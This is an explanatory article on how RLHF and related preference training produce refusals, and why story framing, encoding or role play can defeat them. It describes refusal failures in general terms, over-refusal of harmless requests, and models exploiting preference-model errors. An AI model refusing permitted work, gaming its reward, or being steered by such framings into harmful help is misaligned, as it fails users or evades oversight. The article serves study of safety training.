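# How framing and harmless context affect refusals learned through RLHF

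## Safety training, refusal and framing

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them further to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Much of this training has used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well by those comparisons.

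A model that refuses a plain request often complies when the same request appears inside a story or at the end of a long document. Refusal therefore depends on more than what someone asks for, partly because of how safety training works.

### From pretraining to RLHF

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The pretraining objective is the same for dangerous and harmless text.

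Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their procedure became the standard RLHF recipe. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. A developer can teach refusal the same way, by including harmful requests with refusals as their answers.

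Next comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A second network, which began as a copy of the fine-tuned model, then learned to give any prompt x and answer y a single number, r(x, y). The training assumes that these numbers predict people's choices:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 88%. The scores only approximate what people want. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models fitted to some contractors predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time.

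In the reinforcement learning step, the model writes answers to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each complete answer. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model. No person rates these answers, so errors in the reward model's scores can pass into the model's behaviour.

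InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful, and Ouyang and colleagues prioritised harmlessness only in the final evaluation. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained for both aims in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful one. Reward models fitted to the combined data favoured polite refusals of harmful requests, and RLHF on that data produced a model that was much harder to provoke than one trained for helpfulness alone. *Constitutional AI* (2022) keeps human comparisons for helpfulness but uses an AI model's judgements for harmlessness. Under all these methods, training covers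 refusal only on the prompts that somebody wrote or collected, so the model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises.

Many of the models in refusal research never went through this exact procedure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, which uses the same kind of data, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. They showed that for the best model attainable under the RLHF objective, the reward of an answer equals

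β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, π_ref is the same quantity for the model before preference training, and β sets the strength of the penalty on drift. Put into the formula for people's choices above, this expression takes the place of the reward, the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that applies to the language model directly. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger where the model currently has the two in the wrong order. In practice the main difference is in the answers. PPO-based RLHF scores fresh answers that the model writes during training, while basic DPO learns from a fixed collection.

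*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced another algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the reinforcement learning and makes it cheaper. PPO needs an extra network to estimate how good an answer to expect for each prompt. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

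Answers with a positive Aᵢ become more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them. GRPO does not specify where the scores come from. It is another optimiser for RLHF when they come from a reward model fitted to human preferences, but training may involve no human comparisons when they come from a rule that checks a multiple-choice answer or from another language model acting as judge.

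Commercial developers now combine these training methods. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 that fine-tune several specialist models, train each with a lot of reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one final model. The makers of the leading systems have not published full details. So a finding about a small open model trained with DPO is direct evidence about preference optimisation but only indirect evidence about RLHF as the large companies practise it.

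### One intent in many framings

In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) write z for an intent, c for a context, and g(z, c) for the prompt that results when the intent appears in that context. The intent is what the request would achieve if the model answered it, whatever the wording. The context, or framing, is the wording, format, task, story or stated purpose used to present the intent. The model receives only g(z, c) and has to infer z from it.

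A pupil who wants a sick note that looks as if a parent wrote it can ask for the note outright. He can also ask for a story scene in which a character writes such a note, with its full text, or present the job as office work, a standard letter to fill in with a few details. Each answer contains a note he could hand in at school, even though the requests look like different kinds of task, so z is the same throughout and only c differs.

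Wang and colleagues argue that a model's safety behaviour should be the same across all versions of a request that share the same intent, a property they call context invariance. To measure it, they score a model by intent as well as by prompt. A model passes an intent only if it responds correctly to every version, which is a much stricter standard than average accuracy.

The argument is less clear when context changes what the right answer is. If the person asking for the sick note really is the parent, there is no forgery and no reason to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to label harm. They first asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the text. The same toxic text could hurt someone if it came from a customer's chatbot, but could also help a researcher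 train a better toxicity detector.

The context in a prompt can also be false. A pupil who wants a sick note can claim to be the parent, and his prompt may match a real parent's word for word. A model that sees only the text must treat the two prompts alike, however it is trained. Developers can decide how much an unverified claim should count, based on how often such claims are true and how much harm a false one would do. A false claim would do little harm in a request for a sick note, but could do much more in a request about a dangerous pathogen.

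Context can also be irrelevant to the request. Suppose the pupil pastes in three paragraphs of geography homework before asking for the note. The homework provides no reason to write the note and no information about who is asking, so the right answer stays the same. If the model refuses the bare request but complies after the homework, nobody can defend the change as a sensible response to new information. Harmless filler is therefore a cleaner test of whether refusal follows intent than any stated purpose, which may give the model a good reason to answer differently.

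In the notation, the real parent's statement changes z. The pupil's lie does not change z, but it produces the same prompt as an innocent intent would. The homework changes only c.

### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a test set that a model refuses. Developers want it to be high on harmful prompts, but refusing a harmless prompt is an error called over-refusal. Lambert recalls a common test of early RLHF models in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, and the model answers that harming processes or other living beings is unethical. He attributes this mainly to the developers' choice of training data and the balance they wanted between safety and usefulness, not to RLHF as a method. He says deployment settings also contributed, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's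 message.

A refusal rate on harmful prompts means little without one on harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta whose chat version was trained with SFT and DPO, refused 99% of harmful requests in encoded text. The model could have recognised the harm through the encoding, or it could have been refusing any encoded request. Distinguishing these explanations required testing harmless requests in the same encoding and comparing their refusal rate with the rate for the same requests in plain text.

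Studies that try to overcome refusal usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the attempt worked, but their definitions of success differ considerably. The crudest method searches the reply for stock phrases and counts any match as a refusal. The list in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which follows an earlier study, contains "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". This method would therefore count a complete set of harmful instructions as a refusal if it contained the words "is not".

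The opposite error, counting a harmless reply as a successful jailbreak, is at least as common. A reply can contain no refusal phrase and still be harmless because the model misunderstood the request, kept to generalities, answered a milder question or got its facts wrong. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) compared existing automated evaluators with one that scores how useful a reply is for the forbidden purpose, and found that the existing ones significantly overstated jailbreak success. One reason was that prompts that got past safety training also tended to make the models less capable, so the models complied but answered badly. The StrongREJECT scoring sheet, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), has one yes-or-no item for explicit refusal and separate five-point scales for how convincing and how specific the reply is.

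Replacing the phrase list with a language model judge does not solve the measurement problem either. The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* flagged between 61% and 70% of replies to harmless plain-text prompts as successful attacks. On harmful prompts, the share it flagged was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate. The study reports no attack success rate because the judge was in effect detecting non-refusal.

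Studies also disagree on what harm is. *What Counts as Attack Success?* lists 23 studies that rely on earlier definitions of harm, 18 that use existing models, 12 that use harm ratings and 5 that use safety classifiers, with some overlap. Comparing attack success rates across studies is therefore risky. Comparing framings within one study is safer, as long as the framing does not also change the form of the replies in a way that makes the judge less accurate.

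### Two hypotheses about why refusal fails

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Most later work on framing builds on *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two hypotheses for why jailbreaks work despite safety training.

The competing objectives hypothesis is that safety training fails when it conflicts with other things the model learned to do. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These objectives are compatible for most prompts, but sometimes a refusal would go against an instruction or be an improbable continuation, and the model may then comply despite its safety training. Under this hypothesis, the safety training did cover the request, but the other objectives outweighed it.

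Mismatched generalisation is the hypothesis that safety fails on inputs that are within the model's capabilities but outside its safety training. Pretraining data is much larger and more varied than safety training data, so there are bound to be kinds of input that a model can follow but on which it was never trained to refuse.

The hypotheses suggest different remedies. Broader safety data should help with mismatched generalisation but would not resolve a conflict between objectives. Both problems can occur together. A request inside a story comes with an instruction to continue the story, and such requests may also have been rare in the safety data, so a failure on one could have either cause or both.

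Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all from the spring of 2023. They describe the safety training of such models as fine-tuning on human preferences and AI feedback, so this study, unlike many later ones, concerns models trained with RLHF. Their curated set had 32 harmful prompts, 16 of which were examples from OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-4 and 16 of which were adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. A second set had 317 prompts generated by GPT-4, limited to those that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused in plain form. The researchers did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data, which guards against tuning the test to the prompts. They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not grade the answers for quality, so their figures measure the loss of refusal rather than how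 useful the answers would have been.

GPT-4 answered one of the 32 curated prompts when they were unaltered, and Claude v1.3 answered none. Each of the three models gave an on-topic answer to at least one altered version of every curated prompt. On the held-out set, GPT-4 did so for 96% of the prompts and Claude v1.3 for 99%. The companies have long since replaced all three models, so these figures are historical.

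Two smaller results bear more directly on the hypotheses. When Wei and colleagues removed the conflict between objectives from some prompts but kept their general form, GPT-4 went back to refusing about as often as it did for plain requests, as the competing objectives hypothesis predicts. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seems to have trained specifically against harmful role play, refused every harmful request in the test's role-play framings, but it also refused a harmless control request in them and remained vulnerable to other framings. The extra training seems to have tied refusal to the framing as much as to the harm.

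Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not solve the problem on their own. A conflict between objectives comes from what the training optimises. The InstructGPT objective, for instance, rewards good answers and penalises distance from the earlier model, and a larger network trained on that objective faces the same trade-off. Scale can make mismatched generalisation worse, because a larger model understands more kinds of input and safety training has to cover them all. GPT-4 followed some altered inputs that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not make sense of, and it applied fewer safeguards to them than to plain English.

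Several simpler framings worked far better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, so the stronger model had lost some weaknesses while gaining others. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of scale, because the two models differed in safety training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Still, the central claim about mismatched generalisation has held up in newer models. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) taught models to handle altered inputs through supervised fine-tuning or examples in the prompt, and found that ability on ordinary tasks often carried over to those inputs much better than safety did.

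Wei and colleagues concluded from this that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they named safety-capability parity. They give the example of a filter that runs on a weaker model and so cannot flag inputs that only the main model can read. By the same reasoning, training data has to cover what the model can understand, not only what users typically type.

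Wei and colleagues had no access to these models' weights or training data, and they call their evidence for the two hypotheses indirect. When a prompt defeats refusal in a closed model, the result is often compatible with both hypotheses. To distinguish between them, researchers need models whose training they can change, or whose internal states they can read as the model refuses or complies.

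## How helpfulness and safety compete in the reward

RLHF gives each answer a single score that must reflect both how useful the answer is and how much harm it could do. Refusing a harmful request tends to score well on harm and badly on usefulness. One can calculate from these scores how often a fully trained model would refuse, treating a refusal like any other answer.

### What RLHF optimises

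The formula that turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer is called the Bradley–Terry model. To fit a reward model to it, developers take prompts x that each have a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, and minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

This loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other one. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the loss.

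The reinforcement learning step then looks for the model π with the highest value of

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over the training prompts and the answers that π generates for them. The second penalizes drift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the same prompts and answers. The divergence is zero when every answer has the same probability as before this step.

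Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution one prompt at a time. They define a new set of probabilities,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and putting the result into the objective gives, for that prompt,

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimal model. To get π*, we multiply each answer's probability before training by exp(r/β), then rescale the results so they sum to one.

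Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. For refusing and complying, this leaves

log odds of refusal after training = log odds before training + (r_refuse − r_comply) / β

The odds are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. A model can word a refusal or a compliant response in many ways, but the equation still holds if each r is an average over its group of responses, weighted towards the highest-scoring ones.

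### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the model refuses the pupil's plain request for a forged sick note one time in ten before reinforcement learning, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 9. The scaled gap, which is the reward gap divided by β, is 6. Training multiplies the odds by e⁶, or about 403, which raises them to about 403 to 9, a refusal rate of about 98%.

Now he presents the job as office work. The answer looks more useful, because filling in standard letters is a common task, and less harmful, because the prompt no longer mentions deceiving a school. If the scaled gap falls to 3, the multiplier is about 20 and the refusal rate is 69%. If presenting it as a story lowers the gap to 0, the model refuses 10% of the time, as it did before this training.

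No rule has been broken or switched off in any of these cases. The same objective, at its optimum, produces all three refusal rates.

A framing can also change the starting odds of a refusal. A refusal is an unlikely way to continue a half-written story, which is the kind of conflict Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. The last column of the table shows the effect of a framing that cuts the starting refusal rate from 10% to 1%.

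| Scaled reward gap | Refusal rate if the earlier rate was 10% | Refusal rate if the earlier rate was 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | 69% | 17% |
| 0 | 10% | 1% |

The formula also suggests why a high refusal rate on plain requests can be misleading. If two models start with 1 to 9 odds of refusing, a scaled gap of 7 would give one a refusal rate of 99.2%, and a gap of 10 would give the other 99.96%. These rates would be hard to tell apart in a test of a few hundred prompts, but a framing that lowers both gaps by 5 would reduce them to 45% and 94%.

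Real training rarely reaches this optimum. Bai and colleagues set the penalty coefficient, which corresponds to β, to 0.001. At that value, a reward lead of 0.006 for the refusal becomes a scaled gap of 6, even though it corresponds to a predicted chance of only 50.15% that people would prefer the refusal. A fully optimised model would therefore refuse almost always or almost never, depending on which answer had the slightly higher reward. Bai and colleagues' models stopped well short of this. Their divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100, which makes the penalty less than 0.1, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The formula therefore shows whether a framing makes refusal more or less likely, but it does not predict how often an actual model will refuse.

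### Where the reward gap comes from

The reward gap depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model. In Bai and colleagues' data, the comparisons for helpfulness conflicted with those for harmlessness. The researchers trained preference models (their term for reward models) on 42,000 comparisons at a time and varied the share that came from red-teaming from none to all. A model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and a model trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. A model that had learned nothing relevant would have scored about 50%, so these models had learned preferences that were backwards for the other task.

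Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely solved this, especially in large models. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. They suggested that larger models might be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and that a preference model trained on both kinds of comparison may in effect classify the conversation first and then score the reply by the standard for that class.

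If this two-step account is right, framing could reverse the reward gap rather than only narrow it. A harmful request worded like an ordinary task could end up in the helpfulness class, where a refusal scores worse than an answer. Bai and colleagues offered the account as a way to think about their results and did not test it directly.

The reinforcement learning step was also unbalanced. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A short refusal probably earns a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and the model only has to recognise that the request is harmful to give one. Helpfulness takes more skill, so it improves more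 slowly.

The labels made this worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but little about how to reply well to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues envisioned an excellent reply as one that explains the problem and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the imbalance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

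Later work at the same company reduced the tension with Constitutional AI, which uses AI judgements of harmlessness as feedback. Anthropic (2023) reported that crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants both more helpful and more harmless than those trained with standard RLHF. The new assistants were much less evasive and often explained why they refused.

An explained refusal is one of several options between a flat refusal and full compliance. Another is partial compliance, which gives general information but nothing the user can act on. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate replies to requests, each presented with a benign or a malicious motive. Partial compliance drew less than half as many negative reactions as a flat refusal. The six reward models in the study undervalued it, and training against such a reward model does little to encourage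 it. OpenAI also aims for this middle ground with its "safe completions".

The participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. A reward model trained on users' satisfaction would therefore learn to favour compliance with harmful requests. The safety part of the reward has to come from another source, such as raters instructed to judge harm.

### Reward scores when the wording changes

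Ideally, the reward gap would change only when a framing changes what the answer would achieve. This is hard to check because a reward model's raw scores are not comparable between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that adding any amount c(x) to all the scores for a prompt x changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the ranking of answers to that prompt. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) also notes that, in theory, only score differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful.

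The added amount does not affect the trained model either. In the formula for π*, Z(x) cancels it, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average score. Suppose rewording a prompt lowers a refusal's score from 4 to 2. If the compliant answer's score also falls by 2, the gap between the two scores does not change, so the incentive stays the same.

These shifts are large in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six open reward models' scores on one dataset. Human ratings of the same answers hardly differed between prompts. A fair test of rewording therefore has to compare gaps between scores, or rankings.

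*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) ranked the same four answers under three wordings of a prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model trained on preference pairs, produced the same ranking under all three in only 58% of cases. This is a strict test, since one swap between two nearly equal answers counts as a failure, and the four answers differed mainly in style.

Language models acting as judges could be much less stable. When Zhou and Li asked Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, to rank all four answers at once, it was about as accurate on pairs of answers as the Skywork model but gave the same ranking under all three wordings only 16% of the time. Asking it to score each answer separately raised that to 40% but lowered its accuracy. However, RMGAP's safety prompts are all harmless, and Zhou and Li removed answers containing standard refusal phrases, so their results show how sensitive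 rankings are to wording but do not measure the gap between refusing and complying with a harmful request.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) come closer to that question in *reWordBench*, because its safety items test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate. They changed an existing benchmark in 28 ways, most of them meant to preserve meaning, and checked whether reward models still scored the better answer higher. When a language model paraphrased the prompts and answers, a reward model they had trained in the standard way, on human ratings, lost 11.8 percentage points of accuracy on the safety items and between 4.9 and 6.6 points on each of the other three groups of items. The paraphrases changed the answers as well as the prompts, so the result does not isolate the effect of framing a request differently.

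Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase by penalizing the squared difference between the two scores. On the safety items, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing shrank to 3.9 points. But this model was less accurate than the standard one on the original safety items (78.9% against 84.6%) and on average across all the changed ones (73.1% against 75.3%). The researchers suggest that safety accuracy did not improve because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. On the other three groups, the method improved accuracy on changed inputs.

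Two other studies suggest that reward models do not use the prompt as expected. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored one-word answers to questions about the best and the worst thing ever. Replacing "best" with "greatest" made little difference, but replacing it with "worst" did not simply reverse the scores, as it would if the models treated the two questions as opposites. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that deleting the question from reasoning problems generally changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution. Neither study tested whether reward models also pay little attention to the prompt in safety cases, but if they did, they would be poor at detecting when context makes the same answer harmful.

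Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse because it trains the model toward high-scoring answers, whether or not the scores are deserved. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a preference model to each half and trained language models against one of them. The two preference models agreed at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the one used for training began to give higher scores than the other, a sign that the language models were exploiting mistakes specific to that preference model.

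### Only training prompts count

Even a perfectly consistent reward model would not guarantee consistent refusals, because the RLHF objective averages reward only over the training prompts. The reward model might correctly score a refusal under a framing absent from those prompts, but training would never use that score.

Rare framings also have little effect on the objective, because it is an average over training prompts. If one prompt in a thousand uses a certain framing, a model that always fails on it does worse on only a thousandth of the terms in that average. Bai and colleagues noted that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve a model's worst outputs, but they used the plain preference score for simplicity.

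Adding more prompts does not necessarily add more framings. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model. To produce each new prompt, they showed the model about ten human queries and had it write another. This made the set more diverse, but the new prompts would still tend to resemble those crowdworkers had already written.

### Beam's safety training

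Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this trade-off in detail. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Its safety training used reinforcement learning with a language model as judge, so the report is evidence about how the two rewards compete, but not about RLHF with human preferences.

Reflection AI trained a separate copy of the pretrained model as an "alignment/safety teacher", first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the judge passed responses that answered harmless requests, and responses that refused harmful requests or steered towards something safe. The safety data contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would have passed five tasks in six. The developers also dropped tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably, which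 focused training on difficult cases.

For jailbreak prompts, the judge also received the plain request behind the prompt. In terms of the worked example, this should keep the reward gap from shrinking when a framing makes a request look harmless, because the judge has the plain request even though the model being trained does not. According to Reflection AI, this made the judge more accurate on encoded requests and on harmful requests placed alongside benign questions. It helps only with framings included in the training data.

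The reinforcement learning stage raised the teacher's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, both relative to the rates after fine-tuning. The developers then distilled this teacher and a second one, trained for coding, reasoning and other capabilities, into a single model. Distillation had the opposite effect, lowering refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If the changes compound, the two stages together raised refusal by about 3.5% and lowered harmless compliance by about 1.6%. Reflection AI saw the same pattern throughout its training iterations. On the company's own evaluation, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

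A comparison of teachers suggests that the trade-off itself can improve, although these swings alone look like movement along a fixed one. In early iterations, Reflection AI increased the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the training recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%, so the larger teacher was slightly less safe. The overall result fits Bai and colleagues' finding that larger preference models handled mixed data better. A larger model may be better at telling harmful requests from ones that only look harmful, and so refuse fewer harmless ones.

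### Rewarding reasoning and answers separately

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to improve the trade-off without a larger model. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and first tested four open ones on 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning was mostly harmless, but when it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that such reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has effectively already made. A model that never considers what a request might lead to has little basis for telling an ambiguous request from a dangerous one.

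They therefore rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. The model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning for safety reasoning, and they trained it further with GRPO. For harmful prompts, an automated moderation system scored both parts. Let M be the highest harm score that it gives a piece of text in any category, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two rewards were

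reasoning reward = the smaller of M(reasoning) and 0.3

answer reward = 1 − M(answer)

The cap of 0.3 was meant to stop the reasoning from becoming more harmful than necessary. For harmless prompts, the reward was a helpfulness score, the average of scores from a preference-trained reward model and a language model judge. None of the safety reward came directly from human comparisons.

Adding the two safety rewards together did not work. The answers became safe early in training, and after that training kept making the reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful. Kim and Kumar next ignored responses whose answers were already as safe as possible, but then the reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. Safe reasoning and safe answers tended to occur together in the starting model, and training on the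 sum of the two rewards could not separate them.

The version that worked, SEAR, applies each reward only to its own part of the response. GRPO compares the reasoning scores within a group of responses and uses the result to adjust only the reasoning, then does the same for the answers. A response with harmful reasoning and a safe answer can therefore be rewarded for both, and a bad answer no longer lowers the score of the reasoning before it.

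Kim and Kumar measured the trade-off by combining the rate at which a model withstood two automated attacks with the rate at which it answered harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, using a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squares). SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for the same training with only an answer reward, 0.910 for the version that added the two rewards together, and 0.909 for an earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters. A model that refused everything and withstood every attack would still score 0.71, so the differences between scores are more informative than the absolute values.

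A second test replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model. On one set of harmful prompts, SEAR's answers averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for training on the answer reward alone and 0.894 for training on the rewards added together. On another set, the scores were 0.815, 0.769 and 0.798. Separating the rewards brought a fairly small gain over adding them, and the same moderation system scored this test and supplied the safety rewards in training. Harmful reasoning is also a problem in itself if users can read it.

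## Which cues come to trigger refusal

A reward or a set of example answers determines which response to a prompt is better, but not which part of the prompt the model should base that response on. Most harmful requests consist largely of harmless words, which also come before the refusal in the training data. A refusal trigger is any feature of the input, harmful or not, that training has tied to refusal. Claude v1.3 may have had one, since it refused even a harmless request in the role-play framings that Wei and colleagues tested.

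### How a harmless phrase becomes a trigger

Suppose the safety data includes a pupil's request for help with forging a sick note, followed by a refusal. The forgery is the reason to refuse, but the request also mentions a teacher and asks for help with writing a note. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied what becomes of these harmless parts. They trained models on harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers, using the loss

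L = α Σ ℓ(harmful prompt, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless prompt, helpful answer)

In SFT, ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the supplied answer. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the model learns only from refusals, and lower values give more weight to the helpful answers.

A simplified case shows why harmless prompts matter so much here. Take a cue, such as the word "teacher", that appears in n_h of the harmful prompts and n_b of the harmless ones, and suppose the model has nothing else to go on. If it refuses with probability p whenever the cue appears, the loss on those prompts is

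−α n_h log p − (1 − α) n_b log(1 − p)

and the value of p that minimises it is

p = α n_h / [α n_h + (1 − α) n_b]

With α = 0.2 and 20 harmful prompts that mention a teacher, p falls to 0.2 if 20 harmless prompts also mention one, and to 0.5 if only 5 do. If no harmless prompt mentions a teacher, p is 1 however small α is, even with thousands of harmless prompts about other subjects.

A real model processes the whole prompt, so it could learn to rely on the forgery rather than the teacher as the cue for refusal. But if every training prompt about a teacher is harmful, relying on the teacher gives an equally low loss. The losses differ only if training also includes a harmless prompt about a teacher.

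### Refusal of harmless remainders

To test this, Xue and colleagues needed versions of the harmful training prompts without the harm. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each prompt and then write a harmless request, the remainder, that kept them all. They then gave the remainder to GPT-4o and repeated the process if it did not answer. For example, a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help getting documents out of an office filing cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o could therefore add wording that made the request clearly innocent, as well as remove the harmful parts.

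GPT-4o then rewrote each remainder at three levels. The first level changes the wording but keeps every entity, event and action. The second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number. In the filing cabinet example, the third-level rewrite is only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The main test used an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, altered to refuse very little. Before safety training, it refused 3.6% of the remainders. After SFT on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused 100% of them, and 96% even at the loosest level of rewording. But the loss at α = 1 never penalizes refusal, so a model that had learned to refuse every prompt would get the same figures. The result therefore cannot show that particular cues had become triggers.

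At α = 0.2, the model refused 71% of the remainders, 71% of the first-level rewordings, 64% of the second and 45% of the third. Paraphrasing alone made almost no difference, so the triggers were not exact phrases. Refusal fell as the rewriting removed the people, objects and actions in the original request, which suggests that the model had tied refusal to the subject matter of the harmful prompts.

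A second model, Llama 2's chat version, provides limited evidence of the same pattern after Meta trained it with RLHF. Before Xue and colleagues trained it further, it refused 22% of the remainders and 3% of the loosest rewordings. Nobody outside Meta knows which prompts Meta's training covered, so the difference may only mean that the remainders look more suspicious. After Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the model at α = 0.2, it refused 67% of the remainders and 32% of the loosest rewordings.

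### Harmless data that matches the triggers

If harmless prompts stop a cue from triggering refusal only when they contain that cue, the best harmless training data should resemble the harmful data. Xue and colleagues therefore used 248 remainders with helpful answers as harmless training data, and compared them with about 22,000 prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. They ran the comparison with both SFT and PPO. The PPO run is the closest of their experiments to RLHF, although it used no human preferences and its reward came from a rule that checked whether the response was harmful.

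The table gives their results for the Llama 3 model. Koala contains ordinary user requests, OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SorryBench contains harmful requests.

| Training | Refused, Koala | Refused, OR-Bench | Refused, GSM8K | Not refused, SorryBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 5% | 17% | 0% | 85.7% |
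| SFT with general data | 57% | 99.9% | 96% | 1.4% |
| SFT with matched data | 21% | 59% | 1% | 8.0% |
| PPO with general data | 7% | 98% | 0% | 8.2% |
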